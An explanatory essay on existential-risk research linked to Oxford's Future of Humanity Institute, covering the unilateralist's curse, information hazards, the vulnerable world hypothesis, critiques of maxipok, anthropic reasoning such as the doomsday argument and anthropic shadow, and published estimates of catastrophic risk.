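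In reality, conformity may do much more harm. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues accept that history might not have gone better if everyone had conformed. But they argue that people remember successful rebels better than harmful ones, and that a wider vote might have supported Ellsberg. They also suggest that past scholars were often too deferential for other reasons, so the curse may have pushed them closer to the right level of independence.

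*The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes this concession further. It argues that loyalty, punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of new ideas already hold people back, so a general rule of conformity would slow progress in most fields. The author accepts caution about weapons technology but thinks people in that field already understand the danger. One commenter proposed "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", a compromise close to what Bostrom and his co-authors recommend.

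*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong 2016) accepts the mathematics but notes that many institutions already deal with the problem. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite some doubts, because later trials exist to catch dangerous side effects. Armstrong thought the curse mattered most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI combined all three. He was a colleague of two of the authors, so this is a friendly amendment, but it answers much of the LessWrong objection by clarifying where the principle applies.

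### Dangerous knowledge and the order of inventions

Publishing a discovery is a typical case of the unilateralist's curse, because a single person can do it and it can't be undone. In a 2011 paper, Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm. The harmful information may be detailed data, such as the design of a bomb, or just the idea that such a bomb is possible. Drawing attention to public information can also be dangerous if it helps a malicious person see which of many known facts is worth using.

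Secrecy is hard to organise for the same reason. The physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible and later tried to persuade colleagues not to publish on the subject. He would convince few of them without explaining his reason, but explaining it would spread the dangerous idea. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the claims being withheld. The institute's biosecurity researchers later had to deal with this problem in practice.

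Even if people will eventually invent every useful technology, they may be able to influence which ones come first. Differential technological development is the policy of slowing technologies that raise existential risk and speeding up those that lower it. Bostrom had proposed it by 2002. In his 2014 talk, he tentatively favored slower progress in computer hardware, nanotechnology and synthetic biology, and faster progress in human cognitive enhancement and in methods for controlling AI. He wanted slower progress in hardware because very powerful computers might let people build AI without understanding it well.

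The policy works only if people can tell which technologies are protective. Bostrom found it very hard to say whether faster economic growth was good or bad, and he expected disagreement about most of his list. Synthetic biology could produce both vaccines and pathogens. Slowing a technology also requires cooperation, since a country that holds back alone may only let a less careful rival take the lead. The policy is easiest to defend for work that protects people and has few harmful uses, such as better detection of disease outbreaks.

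### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn a black ball yet, but they cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

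Nuclear weapons could have been what Bostrom called a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. They are hard to make because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments might have tried to close physics departments or ban glass, but the method would have become known and some people would have used it. Even if only a tiny fraction of the population wanted to destroy a city, they could have destroyed hundreds.

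According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Many events that meet this definition would therefore not be existential catastrophes.

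Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- **Type 1:** mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it, as with the glass and battery.
- **Type 2a:** powerful actors gain a strong incentive to cause it. If neither superpower had been able to hide its nuclear submarines, for example, each might have felt safest striking first.
- **Type 2b:** very many actors each have an incentive to do a little harm, and the total is devastating. Global warming would be an example if the same emissions caused 15 or 20 degrees of warming.
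- **Type 0:** a technology has a hidden danger, and people use it in the belief that it is safe. Before the first atomic test, scientists calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and they were right. In 1954 they predicted a yield of 6 megatons for another test and got 15.

Bostrom considers four remedies. The first is to restrict technological development, but stopping it altogether would be unrealistic and might itself count as an existential catastrophe. The second is to try to ensure that nobody has destructive motives, which also seems unpromising to him. The third is very effective preventive policing, mainly against Type 1. Everyone might wear a device with cameras and microphones while software watched for suspicious behaviour. The fourth is effective global governance, mainly against Types 2a and 2b.

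Such a system would itself be a grave danger. A government that could watch everyone could find and stop its opponents, and a world government that did so might never fall, which would be an existential catastrophe.

A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends Bostrom by pointing out that he calls total surveillance necessary only if a sufficiently terrible technology exists, and that he also discusses the downsides of surveillance. Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

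This is a fair reading, but it doesn't settle the practical question. Bostrom says that in some scenarios the surveillance would have to be in place before the invention. People would then have to accept a serious risk of tyranny without knowing whether there was a black ball, and nobody has a good estimate of how likely either is. His narrower proposals are easier to accept. One is for a few closely monitored companies to make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. This would protect against only some threats, but it would not require monitoring the whole population.

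### Is avoiding catastrophe enough?

In current debates about AI, these ideas often support opposite policies. Publishing the weights of a powerful model (the numbers that determine how it behaves) fits the unilateralist's curse, because no one can undo the release and the developer's rivals may think it unwise. But keeping all such models within a few companies or governments concentrates power, which is also the main objection to Bostrom's remedies for a vulnerable world.

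Concentrated power is central to a recent argument against maxipok by Guive Assadi and the philosopher William MacAskill, who helped to found effective altruism. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* summarised the argument in January 2026. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a 1 per cent chance that terrorists will use biological weapons to wipe out humanity. A strong world government could reduce this risk to zero, but it would make authoritarian control permanent and lower the value of the whole future by 5 per cent. The expected value of the future is therefore 99 per cent of that of a safe and free future without the government, and 95 per cent with it. Under maxipok, the government is still the better choice, because a loss of 5 per cent is too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

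MacAskill and Assadi argue that maxipok makes sense only if almost every possible future is either close to the best or close to worthless. This might be true if all surviving societies came to agree on what is good, or if the best use of resources were so much better than any other that other uses added little value by comparison. They doubt both. A dictator who lived forever might never care about morality, and different groups might divide the stars among themselves and use them well or badly, which would produce futures of every value between worthless and best.

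A defender of maxipok could reply that only existential catastrophes have effects lasting millions of years, while ordinary political changes fade. MacAskill and Assadi think, however, that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because software can copy itself exactly, keep backups and check that its goals have not changed. They consider such a lock-in at least as likely this century as extinction. They therefore want longtermists to also work on who controls AI, what values its developers give it, and how countries share out resources in space.

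The arithmetic in their example is convincing, but Bostrom had already allowed in 2014 for smaller changes of direction that maxipok might miss. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Against Maxipok* adds that maxipok is a rule of thumb, so it cannot be false, only more or less useful than other rules. The disagreement is about how often the exceptions arise. If AI can make political arrangements permanent, they could arise in many of the most important decisions of the next few decades, and maxipok would be much less useful than if AI cannot.

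Another reader, commenting on the summary, objected that maxipok is little help when nobody knows how to reduce the risk. Some people want to stop or slow AI development, while others want careful developers to continue so that reckless ones don't succeed first. Both groups say they are trying to prevent a catastrophe, and their arguments closely resemble those on Bostrom's nanotechnology ladder.

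## What can our own existence tell us about risk?

We know from our existence that no catastrophe has wiped out our ancestors, but philosophers and physicists disagree about whether we can infer anything more from it. The question matters because the obvious way to estimate the risk of a disaster is to count past ones, and nobody would be left to count one that killed everyone. Sandberg lists how to think well about very uncertain things among the institute's three main early interests.

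Bostrom had already written a book on the subject, *Anthropic Bias* (2002). His shorter introduction, *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, starts with an example. Suppose you catch a hundred fish from a pond and all of them are longer than six inches. That would normally be good evidence that the pond has few smaller fish, but not if smaller fish can slip through your net.

An observation selection effect is a selection bias that arises from the observer's own existence. For example, we live on a planet that can support life, but we can infer little from this about how common such planets are, because nobody could have evolved on any other kind.

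### Two assumptions

Bostrom discussed two rules for reasoning about such cases. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if someone had picked you at random from all the observers in your reference class who actually exist, at any time. Your reference class is the group of observers you count as relevantly like yourself, such as all humans. Under the self-indication assumption, you should reason as if someone had picked you from all the observers who might have existed, so your existence favours theories with many observers. Bostrom used "self-indication assumption" only for the extra weight this gives to such theories. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, follows the now more common usage, in which the term covers the whole procedure.

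In one thought experiment, a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads, or two identical people in separate rooms if it lands tails. You wake up in one of the rooms. Under self-sampling, the chance of tails is still one half, since somebody was going to wake up either way. Under self-indication, it is two thirds, because tails would have created twice as many people you could be.

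### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed the best-known application of self-sampling. Suppose you think it equally likely that 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live. Roughly 100 billion have been born so far, so your birth rank, your place in the order of all human births, is near 100 billion. If you are a random human, your chance of having that exact rank is 1 in 200 billion if the total is 200 billion, and 1 in 200 trillion if it is 200 trillion. Your rank is therefore 1,000 times as likely under the smaller total, so you should be 99.9 per cent confident that humanity is about halfway through its births. At about 130 million births a year, the remaining births would take less than eight centuries.

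Even an optimist who began 99 per cent confident of the larger total would end up 91 per cent confident of the smaller one.

*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) defends a version of the argument and puts the risk of global catastrophe above 0.2 per cent a year, or about 18 per cent per century. It also points out that the argument limits the number of future people, not the number of years, so humanity could last as long as the Sun if its average population fell to around 10,000.

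The self-indication assumption exactly cancels the doomsday argument. Under this assumption, your existence favours the larger total population by 1,000 to 1, because it contains 1,000 times as many people. Your birth rank then favours the smaller total by the same factor, so the odds are even again.

This has a drawback, which Bostrom illustrated with the story of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two equally good theories. In one, the universe contains a trillion observers, and in the other it contains a trillion trillion trillion. They are about to run an experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because self-indication already makes the larger universe a trillion trillion times more likely. Even if the experiment favoured the smaller universe by a billion to one, the philosopher would bet on the larger at a million billion to one.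 Most people find this absurd, but a 2021 series by Joe Carlsmith, listed on the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Anthropics*, argues for self-indication and includes a defence of the philosopher.

Bostrom rejected the doomsday argument without accepting self-indication. He objected that the argument needs a very broad reference class. If your class contains only people alive in your own century, later generations don't count, and your rank is equally likely on either total. He thought such reasoning deserved scientific respect only when its conclusions held for a range of reasonable reference classes, as a good statistical result holds for a range of starting assumptions.

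The argument also changes if humanity is one civilisation among many. Every civilisation that reaches 100 billion births has somebody with your rank, whether it later dies out or spreads to other stars. If you knew that a third of these civilisations were long-lived, you should give ours a one in three chance of being long-lived, whatever your rank. But you don't know the proportion, and an early rank is more typical if most civilisations die young. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) finds that this version of the argument gives only a mildly pessimistic result under many reasonable starting assumptions.

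In *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (2021), Teruji Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, develops a principle that people should usually match their confidence to the chances they know. For example, if you know that the chance of early extinction is 10 per cent, you should still be 10 per cent confident of it after learning your birth rank.

Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument also treats people as typical of those who share their situation. He argued that at least one of three things is very probably true: almost no civilisations survive long enough to be able to run many detailed simulations of their ancestors, almost none of those that could run them choose to, or we are almost certainly living in such a simulation.

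### Earth's late birth

Fears about a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York State, had led physicists to study three ways it might destroy the planet. It might create a small black hole, or a "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter that converts ordinary matter on contact. It might also trigger vacuum decay, in which space drops to a lower energy state and a bubble of destruction spreads at the speed of light. The physicists argued that cosmic rays have always caused such collisions in nature, so any such disaster would almost certainly come from natural causes rather than the collider.

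That is comforting only if natural disasters of this kind are rare. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued that Earth's survival does not show this. Even if the typical region of space were sterilised every 10,000 years, anyone alive to consider the question would live in a region that had escaped by chance.

For most of the dangers, Tegmark and Bostrom could look for evidence beyond Earth. The other planets of the solar system have not turned into black holes, and many stars more than 10 billion years old are still shining. Nobody could see vacuum decay coming, so for that they used Earth's date of formation instead. If vacuum decay were frequent, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe. Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which suggests that vacuum decay is not frequent.

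Tegmark and Bostrom took an existing model of when habitable planets form and multiplied the number forming at each time *t* by the chance that their region had survived until then, e^(−*t*/*τ*), where *τ* is the average time between catastrophes. They calculated how often an observer's planet would have formed as late as Earth did. If *τ* is 2.5 billion years, this happens 5 per cent of the time, and if it is 1.1 billion years, only 0.1 per cent. They concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that such catastrophes strike a given place less than about once in a billion years. On the Brookhaven physicists' figures, nature produces the relevant collisions at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the annual risk from accelerators below one in a trillion.

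The bound does not cover nuclear war, engineered microbes or other risks that depend on human technology, unless the same thing happens more often in nature. It also does not cover natural disasters that leave a planet habitable, such as a supervolcano that killed every human but spared the bacteria.

In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out a serious flaw. If catastrophes strike only planets that already exist, a planet's chance of surviving its first 4.6 billion years is the same whenever it forms. Earth's late formation is then no evidence of how common catastrophes are. The argument works only for catastrophes that would also have stopped the planet from forming, which a passing strangelet or asteroid would not have done. In the revised version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent, among others, for spotting loopholes, and rely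 on the formation date only for vacuum decay, where his objection has much less force.

Kent also disputed the figure for accelerators. On the most cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven physicists could show only that collider risk was less than a tenth of the natural risk, not a thousandth. He did not find an annual risk of one in a trillion reassuring either, since extinction would also prevent the lives of all future generations. Bostrom's own later figure of 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth supports this objection, because that risk would mean an expected loss of 10,000 of those lives every year.

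### The anthropic shadow

Some disasters kill everyone only some of the time. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that survivors will underestimate these too. Suppose that a huge volcanic eruption has a probability *P* of happening in a given period, and that our ancestors would survive it with probability *Q*. There are observers today if there was no eruption, which has probability 1 − *P*, or if there was one and their ancestors survived, which has probability *PQ*. Survivors therefore find an eruption in their past with probability

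*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

If *P* = 0.5 and *Q* = 0.1, then among 1,000 planets like Earth, eruptions strike 500 and leave survivors on 50. Together with the 500 planets that had no eruption, 550 planets still have observers, and only 50 of those, or about 9 per cent, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption, 50 per cent, is 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues concluded that history can give us no confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone.

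They called the region of unobservable disasters the anthropic shadow. It should affect estimates of how often a hazard occurs if the hazard could have destroyed our ancestors and scientists judge its frequency mainly from traces on Earth. Examples are asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby supernovae and extreme solar flares. They suggested that the shadow may be visible in the record of impact craters, because the largest craters tend to be old. Erosion or chance could also explain gaps in the record, although erosion should remove old craters first. The shadow should hardly affect estimates based on other evidence, such as the chance of a collision with a black hole, which astronomers can judge from what they know of the Milky Way.

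### Why survival is still evidence

The formula is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that Ćirković and colleagues didn't count survival itself as evidence. Survivors' records do tend to contain too few disasters, but survival is also more likely if disasters are rare, and the two effects cancel.

For example, suppose the chance of an eruption in each period is either 50 per cent or 9 per cent (1 in 11), and that nine eruptions in ten are fatal. Life has survived 11 periods, with one eruption on record. Surviving that long is about 280 times more likely if the chance is 9 per cent. Among planets where life survives, a record of exactly one eruption is about 4 times more likely if the chance is 50 per cent. That factor of 4 is the anthropic shadow. Together, the evidence favours the lower chance by about 72 to 1, the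 same ratio you would get by counting eruptions and ignoring that they could have been fatal.

Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth from a safe distance. Her existence doesn't depend on Earth's volcanoes, so she can treat its long survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same facts about its history. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and it is hard to see how that could be evidence about volcanoes.

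The fishing net analogy can mislead. Thomas imagines that somebody carefully designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. Its large holes would then be good evidence that the pond had no small fish, even though the net could never have caught one. Your conclusion should depend on the evidence you have, including the fact that you are in a position to have it, even if you could not have seen anything else.

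Toby Crisford had made a similar case in a 2022 post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, using a game of Russian roulette with two guns. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You are handed one without knowing which, pull the trigger and survive. Your survival is evidence that you have the safer gun. If it weren't, you should be willing to swap guns for the second round, but players who swap survive both rounds only about once in 1,000 games, compared with about half the time for players who keep their gun.

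The best reply is that if there are billions of inhabited planets, some will reach Earth's age however common disasters are, so the existence of observers on old planets is unsurprising. Crisford accepts that the shadow then returns, but only if your reference class is limited to observers at the same point in their planet's history as you. If it also includes people who live earlier, reaching a late date is again evidence of safety. The shadow therefore fails the test Bostrom applied to the doomsday argument, that a conclusion should not depend on one special reference class. One commenter objected that Crisford had used the wrong probabilities, because people can never observe a world without people, but later withdrew the argument.

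Under self-sampling with a broad reference class, the fact that we live so early is still some evidence against safer worlds. Safer worlds have more future people, so a random person in them is less likely to live as early as we do. This is the doomsday argument again, and self-indication removes it in the same way. Thomas accepts that his analysis relies on a contested view about when people should match their confidence to known chances.

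Thomas also applies his criticism to the selection-effect checks in a later estimate of extinction risk from the fossil record, and to Tegmark and Bostrom's bound. Our region of space has survived for 13.7 billion years, and the simplest calculation from that fact alone rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, an average gap of less than 4.5 billion years between vacuum decays. Tegmark and Bostrom's more elaborate method ruled out only gaps below 2.5 billion years. If Thomas is right, they were correct that vacuum decay is rare, but their bound was weaker than it needed to be.

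### Deciding without the probabilities

Armstrong thought the dispute over the two assumptions might have no answer, and that people could do without one. He worked through the puzzle of Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put her to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of the day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" say one half, as self-sampling implies, because she always knew she would wake and has learned nothing new. "Thirders" say one third, as self-indication implies, because heads accounts for one of three awakenings that feel the same.

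Armstrong asked instead what she should pay. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that is worth £1 if the coin landed tails. After tails she will face the same choice twice and must decide the same way both times. If she wants to raise as much money as possible for some cause, tails doubles her gain, and at a price of £*x* her expected profit is

½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½ × *x* = 1 − 1.5*x*.

She should pay up to 67p, like a thirder. If she cares about the average welfare of her waking selves, the gain after tails counts only once. Her expected benefit is then ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x*, so she should pay up to 50p, like a halfer. In both cases she uses only the ordinary probability of a coin toss, and the prices differ because of what she values.

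Anthropic decision theory extends this to people who are not identical. An agent looks for what Armstrong calls a self-confirming linking, a belief about how two agents' choices are related that comes true if both of them hold it. The belief that both will decide the same way is often self-confirming. The agent then assumes the linking holds and chooses the best policy, using the probabilities that an outsider would give to each possible world.

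Armstrong used the theory to explain away both of the earlier puzzles. Suppose the smaller universe contains one presumptuous philosopher and the larger contains a trillion trillion. A philosopher who wants everyone to do well should accept bets on the larger universe at a trillion trillion to one, because if that universe is real, all the other philosophers in it will win too. A selfish philosopher should bet at even odds.

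In the doomsday case, someone who wants to maximise average welfare might be offered one of two coupons, each with an even chance of paying £1. One pays if humanity reaches 200 trillion people instead of stopping at 200 billion, and the other depends on an unrelated coin toss. She will value the second about 500 times as highly, because it can pay out even if humanity stops at 200 billion, when £1 would raise the average far more. She behaves as if she expected doom, but she thinks it no more likely than an outsider would. Armstrong concluded that the doomsday argument gives no reason to fear extinction more than the objective probabilities warrant.

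Other work suggests that decisions might still give a reason to prefer one answer. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) considers versions of Sleeping Beauty in which the payoffs from each awakening add up. If Beauty counts only what her choices cause, she always maximises her total expected payout as a thirder, but sometimes fails to as a halfer. Armstrong could answer that adding up the payoffs already assumes she cares about the total. Even with his theory, though, a government deciding how much to spend on monitoring volcanoes needs an estimate of how often they erupt, which has to come from geology.

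### What this means for estimates of risk

For natural disasters, the correction that Ćirković and colleagues proposed looks like a mistake, and multiplying an eruption rate by 5.5 because of it would probably make the estimate worse. Scientists should still correct for the many ordinary problems in the geological record, such as erosion and the small number of very large events.

The doomsday argument is harder to dismiss. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) combines two probabilities: that a person with exactly your memories exists, and that you are that person. As the number of observers grows, the first rises and the second falls at the same rate, so they cancel. Your existence then shows only that the universe was likely to produce somebody, which doesn't support the presumptuous philosopher's preference for theories with more observers. But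 your birth rank fixes your place in the sequence of humans, and a larger future population doesn't make that place more likely to contain you. Nothing therefore cancels the doomsday factor, which is one divided by the total number of humans.

Brewer and colleagues also think Bostrom's worry about reference classes is mostly unfounded, provided the class is large enough for the question. Counting all species of the genus *Homo*, for example, gives a higher birth rank but the same kind of result for that larger group. They even accept that the last human alive should take their position as evidence that few people had lived before them, though in practice other evidence about the past would outweigh it.

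They describe the effect on very large totals as mild, but that depends on the comparison. It still shifts the odds between totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion people by a factor of 1,000. Someone with good independent evidence about humanity's prospects can largely ignore the effect, but nobody has such evidence about the next million years. The argument also doesn't show which danger will end humanity or what would prevent it, so it is a poor guide to action. Deep history helps little with the man-made dangers that the institute increasingly worried about, as Ćirković and colleagues acknowledged, since the geological record contains no nuclear wars or engineered pandemics to count.

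## How did the institute put numbers on existential risk?

The institute began by asking people to guess. In July 2008, it circulated an informal questionnaire at its Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. Participants gave their best guess of the chance that various disasters would happen before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the median answers:

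| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
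| All causes | – | – | 19% |

The median estimate for AI is the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, so many respondents presumably thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would kill everyone. They thought natural pandemics were likely to kill millions but very unlikely to kill everyone.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers not to take the results too seriously. They had left out people who skipped a question, although some may have meant that the chance was zero. Counting those blanks as zeros could lower the median a lot. For example, if 60 people answered and another 40 left a blank that meant zero, the true median would be about the tenth-lowest of the 60 answers, not the thirtieth. They also warned that people tend to give a higher total when a question splits an event into named parts, which is called unpacking bias, and to overrate dangers that come easily to mind.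 They did not report how many people took part. People who attend a conference on catastrophes also probably worry about them more than most.

### What 200,000 years of survival can show

For natural risks, the institute had better evidence than opinion. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, started from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of natural extinction is *m* in every year, the chance of surviving that long is

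(1 − *m*)^200,000.

If *m*, the annual risk of human extinction from natural causes, were 1 in 14,000, humanity's chance of surviving as long as it has would be less than one in a million, so a risk that high is almost impossible to reconcile with our survival. If *m* were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about 10 per cent, so a risk above that level is unlikely but not excluded. The method covers all natural hazards at once, including unknown ones, so it doesn't require a list of them.

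These percentages are the chance that we would have survived at a given level of risk. The probability that the risk is that high also depends on what someone believed beforehand. When the chance of survival is as small as one in a million, though, only extreme prior beliefs would make much difference.

Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, lowers the upper bound from 1 in 87,000 a year to 1 in 870,000, or roughly 1 in 8,700 per century. This assumes that earlier human species faced dangers similar to ours.

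Observer bias, the problem behind the anthropic shadow, could distort estimates based on past survival. If it takes a long time to develop science, anyone able to study the fossil record will find a long history of survival, however dangerous the world is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested four models of how a species becomes able to make scientific observations. The species might need one lucky step with a constant chance each year, one step that becomes likelier over time, several steps in sequence, or a fixed amount of time.

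In the first model, the bias is small. Even if the lucky step would normally take billions of years, the bound rises only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000, because the few species that developed science in a very dangerous world would have done so unusually fast. For example, if extinction typically came after 1,000 years and science after a million, the rare survivors would develop science after about 1,000 years on average and would look back on a short history.

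The bias can be severe in the fixed-time model, and in versions of the second and third models that make early science almost impossible. If science always took exactly 200,000 years, we could learn nothing about extinction risk from having survived that long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find these assumptions implausible. With an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is below 1 in 200 million, and they doubt that anyone could be confident that early science was even less likely than that. They also point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, so human development evidently did not follow a fixed timetable. If Thomas's criticism of the anthropic shadow is right, even the small correction is unnecessary.

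Other evidence fits the bound. Fossils suggest that a typical mammal species has at most about a 1.8 in a million chance of extinction each year, and *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years. The frequency of large volcanic eruptions, which one estimate puts at one every 17,000 years, fits least well. But the largest eruption of the past 2 million years happened about 74,000 years ago, and people in South Africa seem to have thrived before and after it.

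The bound does not apply to new dangers, or to old ones that modern life has made worse. Air travel can spread a natural disease, and a government might mistake an asteroid strike for a nuclear attack. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but that conclusion requires further assumptions. For example, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If a nuclear war had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their most cautious bound. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption that the fossil record can't support.

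### When the calculation itself may be wrong

At the 2008 conference, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva, below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). That is far smaller than the chance that a physicist has made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed why this matters. A safety report gives the probability of disaster only if its argument is sound. The full probability is

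P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound.

Suppose a report calculates that the risk of a disaster is one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure. The same possibility would hardly change a calculated risk of 10 per cent.

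A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in a paper is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Errors can enter at three levels. The background theory can be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. A model can leave something out, such as the lithium reaction that made the 1954 nuclear test much larger than predicted. Or someone can miscalculate, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

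An influential study for the Brookhaven collider had put the risk from strange matter below 2 in a billion for each year of operation. Its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated risk. After the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the study had not accounted for observer bias. Ord and colleagues add that Tegmark and Bostrom's correction could be flawed too, since it depends on anthropic reasoning and a complex model of planet formation.

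For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable loss. There were then about 6.5 billion people, so a limit of 1,000 expected deaths allows a total risk of about 1 in 6.5 million. If the chance of a serious flaw in the safety argument is 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given such a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. They stressed that these numbers were only an illustration, but thought anyone who considered the collider safe enough should defend a set of numbers like these.

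"Probing the Improbable" praised the LHC's safety analysis for using several arguments. Established physics implies that tiny black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, in which case Earth would already have trapped the ones that cosmic rays create. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could consume Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If three independent arguments each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, all three would fail only once in a million cases. In practice the arguments share some physics, so the benefit is smaller.

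Ord and colleagues argue that the method does not forbid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, holding on to it is just as likely to do so. They also apply the method to their own argument. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion is right, the weighted average of the two estimates is still about one in 10 million.

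The formula can't provide the chance of disaster when the argument fails. Most flawed safety arguments concern things that are safe anyway, and critics and defenders of a collider could choose very different values for that chance. The formula is most useful for showing that a figure like 10⁻⁴⁰ cannot be a reasonable overall estimate, and that independent checks reduce risk more than adding decimal places to the estimate does.

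### Toby Ord's one in six

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) was the institute's most ambitious attempt to quantify existential risk. Sandberg calls it the first book-length treatment of the subject for a wide audience. That is debatable, because the astronomer Martin Rees had published *Our Final Century* in 2003. But Ord was unusual in giving an estimate for each danger. These are his chances of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years:

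| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1 billion |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1 million |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| AI not aligned with human values | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
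| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

The estimates cover permanent collapse as well as extinction, and they count a catastrophe as happening at the point of no return, even if the deaths come later. Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low.

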